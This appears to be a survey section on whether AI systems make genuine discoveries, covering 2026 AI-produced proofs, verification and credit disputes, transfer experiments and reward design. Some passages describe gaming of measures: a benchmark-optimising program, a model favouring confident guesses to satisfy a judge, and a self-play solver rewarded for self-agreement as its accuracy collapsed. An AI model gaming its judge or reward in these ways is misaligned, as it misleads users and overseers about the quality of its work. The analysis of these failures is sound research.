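Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover have made discoveries by this definition, and they could not have copied those solutions from human data. This is strong evidence against the view that systems built on model outputs can only reproduce what people supplied.

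Most of the discoveries are new results reached by known methods. The organisers of the chip-programming competition found that TTT-Discover's approach resembled that of the best human entries "but executed on better". A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a more important result. TTT-Discover beat the best human in the geometry contest by 65 points out of about 567,000. Its program for cell data included steps that directly optimise the benchmark's measure of error, and a biologist who reviewed it warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights.

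Writing the score can be a large part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues could usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders rather than counting the pairs that touch. With a count, moving two cylinders from far apart to almost touching would earn nothing. Scoring the distances made the search go faster and further.

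A fixed score also limits how long a search can keep producing anything new. When packing 26 circles into a square, three systems reached the same total radius, 2.635983, and a fourth came within a millionth of it. If that is the maximum, further search cannot improve it. Endless novelty would need a supply of new problems as well as better solutions.

No one has yet shown that any of these systems can produce worthwhile objectives of its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which feature to add next, and Recursa writes practice tasks, but both do so to raise a score that people chose. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but leave this to future work. Doing so would raise a problem that self-play loops already face, since a system that sets its own goals could choose ones that are easy to meet or that nobody else has reason to care about.

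People have found new questions in these systems' results. One of AlphaEvolve's constructions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it. The mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, saw that the idea was worth pursuing beyond its score.

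## Mathematical and scientific results by frontier models in 2026

Search systems that need gradually improving scores cannot find most proofs. In 2026, however, general-purpose language models began to prove theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. How much each case matters to the dispute over novelty depends on whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new, how original the method is, and what people contributed.

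### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and produced no new proofs. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". The solutions GPT-5 found were correct, but a problem can stay on a list of open problems after it has been solved if nobody notices the solution.

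One way to rule out such finds is to use problems with unpublished solutions. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried all ten and, after expert feedback, believed at least five of its proofs were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians who posed them found solutions. The models could not have memorised the solutions, but the mathematicians already had them, so First Proof tested the models' ability and did not produce new theorems.

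A proof announced in May 2026 concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the points form a square grid with a spacing of 1/5, each point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Each pair has two ends, so the grid has about 6n pairs. Larger grids with a well-chosen spacing do better, but the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids.

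An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The number of neighbours per point grows like n^δ, which would eventually exceed the number in any grid even if δ were only 0.01. Nolan's *OpenAI Just Disproved an 80-Year Erdős Conjecture* reports that the proof is about 125 pages long and uses infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory. The mathematicians Tim Gowers and Will Sawin checked the proof, and Sawin sharpened the result.

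In eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Jacob Tsimerman said that the proof impressed him and that he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. One of his colleagues spoke of "ingenious ideas". Circumstances favoured the model, because most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove Erdős right, and few specialists in this kind of geometry know the number theory that the counterexample needs. The result was new, and the method was a surprising use of known tools from a distant field. It is hard to say how often the model could do this, because OpenAI did not report every problem the model failed to solve.

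In August, OpenAI followed this with ten results from an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians objected to the papers' academic standards.

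### What Lean certifies

For the August results, the model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof. For checking the logic of the proof, Lean is close to the ideal checker described in the theory section.

Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If an error in the definition of "prime" included every odd number, the statement would become trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it while the real conjecture remained unproven. Lean's own conventions can also cause such errors. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning. A person who knows the subject has to read the definitions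 and the final statement, but does not need to read the proof.

A certificate may also leave out part of the argument, because some formal proofs assume standard results without proving them. Even a complete certificate is not evidence that a theorem is new or important, or that its proof contains an original idea. All ten papers that GPT-5 found in 2025, for example, could have passed the check.

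### A fluid that breaks down

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a much bigger result, with a Lean certificate. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and f is an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, so the equation is Newton's second law. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians call such growth a blow-up or singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

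The official description of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem allows four answers. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. In the flow it describes, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, while a vortex spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite.

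An outside force might seem to make this easy, and a simpler equation shows why it does not. Suppose a quantity u changes at the rate u² + f. Anyone can choose a u that becomes infinite at time 1 and then calculate the necessary force,

f = du/dt − u².

For u = 2/(1 − t), the force is −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite and so is no longer smooth. For u = 1/(1 − t), both terms on the right equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and no force is needed. OpenAI's proof needed a similar cancellation for a fluid in three dimensions. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, and what remains after they cancel has to be a smooth force.

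The theorem fits the official wording, but it does not answer the question that interests many specialists most, which is whether a fluid can break down without an external force. A fluid could break down under one carefully designed force and still behave well without any, so statements A and C could both be true. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

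### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training the model behind the proof since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try their model on all the problems that were still open. They ran many copies of it as agents, which could exchange messages within a group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups received different versions of each problem. For example, some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

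The researchers also set some problems they thought were easier, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and produced a proof that a flow can blow up even without an outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof as a starting point. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

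A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, on a call with reporters, put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

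People chose the problem, listed its versions, thought of trying the Euler equations first, decided which line looked promising and arranged for the best ideas to be shared. By OpenAI's account, they did not supply the mathematical argument. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown guessed that the multi-agent system contributed less than 10% of the success, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which draws on reporting by Scientific American. OpenAI had not tested how long a single agent would have taken, because such comparisons are expensive.

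### Whose idea was it?

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and was collaborating with him privately. With help from several language models, they had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, which is not a Millennium problem. They found the proof on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later. They published it late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. This was sooner than they had wanted, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of their papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

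Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains the Spaniards' method as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force, and together the layers form a singularity. But the sum of the forces was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. Both AI-assisted teams seemed to have overcome this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

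This would have made OpenAI's proof the last step of a human research programme. But according to ITHome, Gonzalo Cao-Labora and other experts who examined the proof later told Scientific American that it did not appear to follow the Spanish route and that the similarities might be superficial. If they are right, the method is more original than it first seemed, and OpenAI announced the proof without fully understanding it.

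The dispute over credit concerns data as well as ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex for months and had entered unpublished drafts into it. OpenAI first said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In an update on 10 September, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result, even through training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) acknowledges that no evidence has emerged that the drafts trained the model. Outsiders cannot check this while the model and its training data are secret. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the forced Euler problem. Its own Euler result is a different theorem, which does not involve a force.

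Mathematicians had assumed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof was a translation of the 166-page written paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but the Lean code does not verify the paper's argument, which people will have to check themselves.

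Buckmaster and Alpöge returned to the problem on 20 November with a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. This would settle the version of the problem that specialists care about more. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported the claim two days later, nobody outside the team had checked it, and the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

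### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes proof took an enormous effort to produce a single result. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, claimed that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company gave no details at first. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

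OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. If each family answered one problem, the published share would be about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Nobody outside the company knows how hard the other problems were. The number of problems posed is still useful, because earlier announcements had reported successes without the number of attempts.

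The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs when Techno-Science published *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others. One day of reading is far too little to estimate how many errors remain, and checking the results without Lean proofs may take years.

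OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If true, this would contrast with the 10,000 agents of September and leave little room for human guidance. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain a good deal of mathematics. AlphaEvolve did much better on one problem once the researchers had told it which growth rate was possible. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommends treating OpenAI's claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results.

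Nine mathematicians had asked for the prompts in advance. They form the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they decided to set up an independent body instead. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains that members receive no payment from AI companies and remain free to criticise them in public.

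AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, and the time and cost for each result. It also asks them to cite earlier work even if the model rediscovered it, to formalise proofs where possible, and to report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. This information would help answer all four questions about a result. OpenAI gave the number of problems, the average amount of computation and summaries of the reasoning behind ten results, but neither the prompts nor the model's name.

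AGMAI had also asked companies not to test advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. It has not endorsed the October findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release altogether and disputes that it advances mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. Its objection concerns the purpose and manner of the work and does not settle whether the theorems are true and new.

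### A strip without zeros

The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s with a real part above 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at certain points, and these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below x. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the estimate is off by at most about x^θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would make the error as small as it can be.

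Before October 2026, nobody had proved the bound for any fixed θ below 1. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof for θ = 7/8 in one manuscript and for the weaker θ = 11/12 in another. The difference is clearest for a large x, such as 10^48, below which there are about 9 × 10^45 primes.

| No zeros beyond | Error at most about | Accuracy of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11/12 | 10^44 | about 1% |
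| 7/8 | 10^42 | about one part in 9,000 |
| 1/2 (Riemann Hypothesis) | 10^24 | about 22 digits |

The zeros lie symmetrically around 1/2, so the stronger claim confines them to a strip between 1/8 and 7/8. Norton (2026) stresses in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that such a strip still leaves the Riemann hypothesis open. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, nevertheless thought that a person who had proved the stronger claim would receive "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for a mathematician under 40.

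The proof relies partly on techniques that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. Dunn reviewed the 11/12 manuscript and said on 22 October that he believed it was correct, while he and others continued to check the argument and its sources. He thought it was too early to tell whether it would help with the full hypothesis. How much people contributed to this result is less clear than for most of the collection. It was an exception to OpenAI's fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it readable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The theorem was clearly new in October, and specialists considered it a major one. Its method seems to combine techniques from recent human papers with steps that nobody had managed to take.

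### The Riemann Hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof is correct, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, which immediately implies the earlier boundary at 7/8. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

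The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several different proof-checking programs had accepted every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared their "full confidence" in the proof. A physics student claimed to have found a flaw but has not persuaded the experts. Because the hypothesis is short to state, it is much easier to confirm that the Lean file is about the right problem.

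Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a simpler setting he already understood, where two different ideas could be combined, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reprints his example of one. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument counts some points several times. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so the new proof imitates it with a long chain of transformations. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge presented this as a step that would astonish other mathematicians.

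This may be the best candidate so far for a new method from a language model. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But it will be hard to judge how original the ideas are until someone can read them. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He admits that he does not yet understand some of Claude's parts and expects much of the argument to prove unnecessary. It is also unclear from his account who first had the new idea in the simpler setting. Meanwhile, Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft proof of some 900 pages, written without AI, and if it is correct,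 people were already close to solving the problem themselves.

Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics aims to answer the question "why?", which this proof does not do. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he wrote on his blog that a proof and the understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things" and added, "Now the work on RH can begin".

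On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists compared the statement in the Lean code with the official problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. This proof draws more clearly on earlier work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thought Balaban's programme was very complex but faced no fundamental obstacle, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem,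 which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

### Recombination and new knowledge

These cases rule out the view that language models can only repeat known results. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were in no training set, and the checks on both are strong. The weaker view that models only recombine known ideas is harder to test. The Yang–Mills result fits it well, since a model completed a known programme. The May proof also fits if applying number theory to a geometry problem counts as recombination, but mathematicians have been much admired for that kind of recombination. If readers of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs eventually find ideas in them that have no clear source, the weaker view will be hard to defend.

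Outside mathematics, the same four questions are harder to answer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an enzyme system that Claude had helped to discover, and a group in Copenhagen responded with an account of its own four years of work on the system. Laboratory experiments can test whether the enzymes work as claimed, but they cannot show how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the researchers whose findings it may have received.

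### What went into the models

The 2026 results are less direct evidence about AI-generated data because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed what they trained these models on. Comments by OpenAI's researchers about an earlier model suggest that such data mattered. In July 2025, that model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received very little Olympiad-specific training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so at least part of that model's training data was AI-generated. The 2026 models probably learned in a similar way, but nobody outside the companies can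 tell how much of their ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from human text.

The Navier–Stokes effort provides more direct evidence of a different use of model outputs, in which a model builds on model-written mathematics to reach a new result. The agents that found the proof worked from an Euler proof that other agents had written and a digest of ideas that Codex had compiled from several groups. As in AlphaEvolve, this material went into prompts and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, did not change the model's weights. OpenAI did not run the same agents without the Euler proof, so it is unknown how much that proof contributed.

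The 722 manuscripts could now serve as training data in the stricter sense, since they are public under an open licence. Where a main result has a Lean proof, a developer can check the logic before training a model on it. Manuscripts without such a proof would be unchecked model output, including any errors that remain after the first corrections.

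## Whether gains carry over to tasks without a cheap check

A computer can quickly check a proof or a program, but not whether a negotiator got a good deal or a manager hired the right person. Models have produced new mathematics and faster programs, where such checks exist. General intelligence would also require competence at tasks like negotiation and hiring. Models might acquire it if skills practised on checkable tasks transfer to these tasks, if developers build checks for them, or if systems learn from the results of acting in the world.

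### From mathematics to other tasks

Researchers test transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions, excluding those with wrong final answers. The other learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts, with a reward for correct answers. Both versions therefore learned from model-written text that was checked against the same known answers.

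The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions. "Other tasks" includes following instructions, common sense, and answering questions in a conversation.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating filtered solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
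| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(For the last model's other reasoning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation improved reasoning but made the model worse at many other things. For example, its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, whereas the score after reinforcement learning was 70.0. To see why, Huan and colleagues looked for tokens in each model's answers that the base model would have ranked differently. In a resignation email, they found 158 such tokens from the imitating model and only 14 from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The 158 included many like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. A model's own attempts are already close to how it writes, so training on them changes it less. More than 20 models from other developers showed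 the same contrast between the two methods.

The gains may be partly superficial. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the planning benchmark from 10.7 to 65.4, but the base model perhaps scored so low because it had never learned to answer in the required form. Without that benchmark, the average gain in other reasoning is 9.5 points instead of 20.8.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied both the subject of the training and the source of the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs, the prompts were mathematics problems, and a program compared the final answer with the right one. In others, the prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, and a reward model scored the answers. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

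| Training prompts | Reward from | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

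The conversation score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4. Practice in mathematics transferred well, raising the score from 26.5 to 64.2, but chat training raised it to 79.4. General-Reasoner, a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, still scored only 65.0.

More surprisingly, chat training, which never used a correct answer, improved mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Yin and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to format their answers, and found that most of the gain came from fewer reasoning mistakes. The most likely explanation is that any of these rewards draws out abilities the base model already had. This may also explain some of Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics from training on code. If so, these experiments are weaker evidence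 that practice in one field creates new skill in another.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models that learned to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice at judging mathematics also made a model better at judging programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper suggests that tests of programs give a noisier signal, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. Transfer of judging skill would be especially useful, because a model that learned to judge work in one field could help build checks in another.

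### Rubrics and model judges

Reward models are one way to build a check where no correct answer exists. In the usual design, the model gives each answer A a score r(A), and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of the time. Once the reward model has learned to fit people's choices, developers train another model to maximise

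average score − β D(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference model, usually the starting one, and D is the divergence from the theory section. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable. Yin and colleagues set β to zero in their runs.

Another way is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a business plan, the criteria might be that it identifies its customers (weight 1), estimates its costs (weight 1) and explains why customers would leave a competitor (weight 2). A plan that omits only the cost estimate gets a reward of 3/4. The rubric replaces a question that nobody can easily answer, whether the business will succeed, with questions that a careful reader can answer.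 But a plan could meet all three criteria and still fail because nobody wants the product. Good criteria are also hard to write. For Recursa, the system for legal work, researchers had to revise 46 criteria.

A model can learn to score well with its judge without doing the task well. Suppose a judge gives one point for sound advice and half a point for a confident tone. On a hard question, the model's best guess is sound one time in ten. A confident guess earns 0.6 points on average, while an honest statement that the evidence is unclear earns nothing, so training will favour the guess.

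In an extreme case, Pu and colleagues ran self-play without a filter for faulty problems. Their solver received the full reward for agreeing with itself while its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%.

A separate judge can do much better, at least for a while. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, models trained with the reward model wrote longer answers as their prompts became more open-ended, and judges often favour long answers. But when the researchers discounted length and formatting, the best model's conversation score fell only from 79.4 to 77.0, so it had learned more than to write at length. However, the judges in the final test were also language models, so any bias they share with the reward model would look like an improvement in quality.

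People's tastes also differ, which makes open-ended work harder to judge than arithmetic. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers, with 25 people judging each item. Language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A judge with a single scale tends to reward one taste even when several are reasonable, and a model trained against it may learn to write only for that taste.

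### *The Goodhart Singularity*

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies it to the idea that AI systems could improve themselves inside a data centre until they surpass people at everything. He expects such systems to get better at their tests without getting much better at what the tests are meant to measure. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will require AI to be used throughout the economy, which would take longer.

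He first claims that a system gets good at most things only by practising them. As evidence, he points to how uneven models' abilities are, since a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, where an engineer may spend a week on an environment to fix a single observed failure. This work would be unnecessary if practice in a few fields produced general ability. The transfer experiments contradict a strict version of his claim, because practice in mathematics improved programming and conversation. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which transfer helps up to a point and further progress needs practice on the task itself.

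The next premise is that the data for such practice often do not exist. The web is full of advice on negotiating, but it has few records of negotiations that show each offer and its result. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is different because published code is the work itself. He adds that a method for learning from fewer examples would not help where there are none. For many office tasks, though, companies have private records such as emails, drafts and case files, so the problem is partly one of access. Reed accepts that developers could get data from their customers, and expects the owners of such data to have considerable bargaining power.

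Reed then argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, partly because an AI system could not judge success at a task it has never really done. It might design a successor to run restaurants and test it on simulated ones, but only a test in a real restaurant would show whether the successor was better. Even in programming, where checks are good, he cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders had accepted. If a model were trained on such solutions, only a little more than half of its training set would be acceptable, by the checker calculation in the theory section.

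The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers will buy at a certain price depends on choices they have not yet made, so no simulator can look up the answer. Reed gives the example of a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing for it, but his plans usually become useless within minutes because the other players do not behave as he imagined.

AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself and still beat the program that had defeated a human champion. This does little to counter Hayek's point, because the rules of Go decide who has won and a strong enough move works against any opponent. A good offer in a negotiation depends on what the other side wants. Hayek's point is strong for markets and politics and weaker for engineering, where a simulator can rely on known physics. In medicine, the facts exist before anyone acts on them, but someone still has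 to measure them, and a well-designed trial may be enough for that without wide use in the economy.

One commenter raises substantive objections to the essay. The first is that models sometimes generalise suddenly after long training (known as grokking), so slow progress so far doesn't rule out a jump. This is hard to assess because nobody knows where the jump would come. The commenter also suggests that industries where AI is easy to deploy could supply plenty of training data at low cost. This accepts that progress needs data from real use and disputes only how slow it would be.

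Forethought poses a more direct challenge by arguing that AI could devise a learning method as efficient as a person's. A system with such a method could learn a new job after starting it, so it would not need to practise everything in advance. Reed replies that comparing two such methods requires testing them on a varied set of real problems. But those problems need not include every job the system will later do. A developer could hold back some fields from training and see which method learns them fastest, although the chosen method might still fail at jobs quite unlike the ones it was tested on.

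### Learning on the job

A system that learned from the consequences of its actions would depend less on transfer and artificial judges. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models lack this ability, in an exchange that thezvi reprints and answers in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, and he thinks a model that starts every session afresh with longer instructions is in much the same position.

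thezvi thinks this underestimates what notes can do, since a model can read hundreds of thousands of words before it starts and can write tools for itself. He also argues that long tasks usually divide into parts that are easy to check. To prepare a tax return, a system has to find receipts, copy figures and fill in forms, and it can practise each of these with clear feedback. This works for tax returns because the rules say how the parts fit together. A company can hire competent people, price its product sensibly and still fail because the product was a bad idea.

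Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, describes learning at work as a process much like reinforcement learning. People see for themselves, or hear from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and they adjust. He thinks AI systems could do the same, but that they learn less from each experience and judge their own work less reliably once training starts to exploit that judgement. He regards these as differences of degree.

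Recursa gives some evidence on both sides. It learned only by revising written notes and guides, much like Patel's saxophone teacher, and improved a good deal at legal tasks, but it gained little from practice tasks it wrote for itself. So notes can carry useful lessons, at least for work done in text, but most of the lessons came from the benchmark's tasks and feedback. That feedback came from a model grading against a rubric, which is faster and more detailed than the feedback most real decisions provide. A manager may wait years to find out whether a hire was good, and may never learn how a rejected candidate would have done.

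### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

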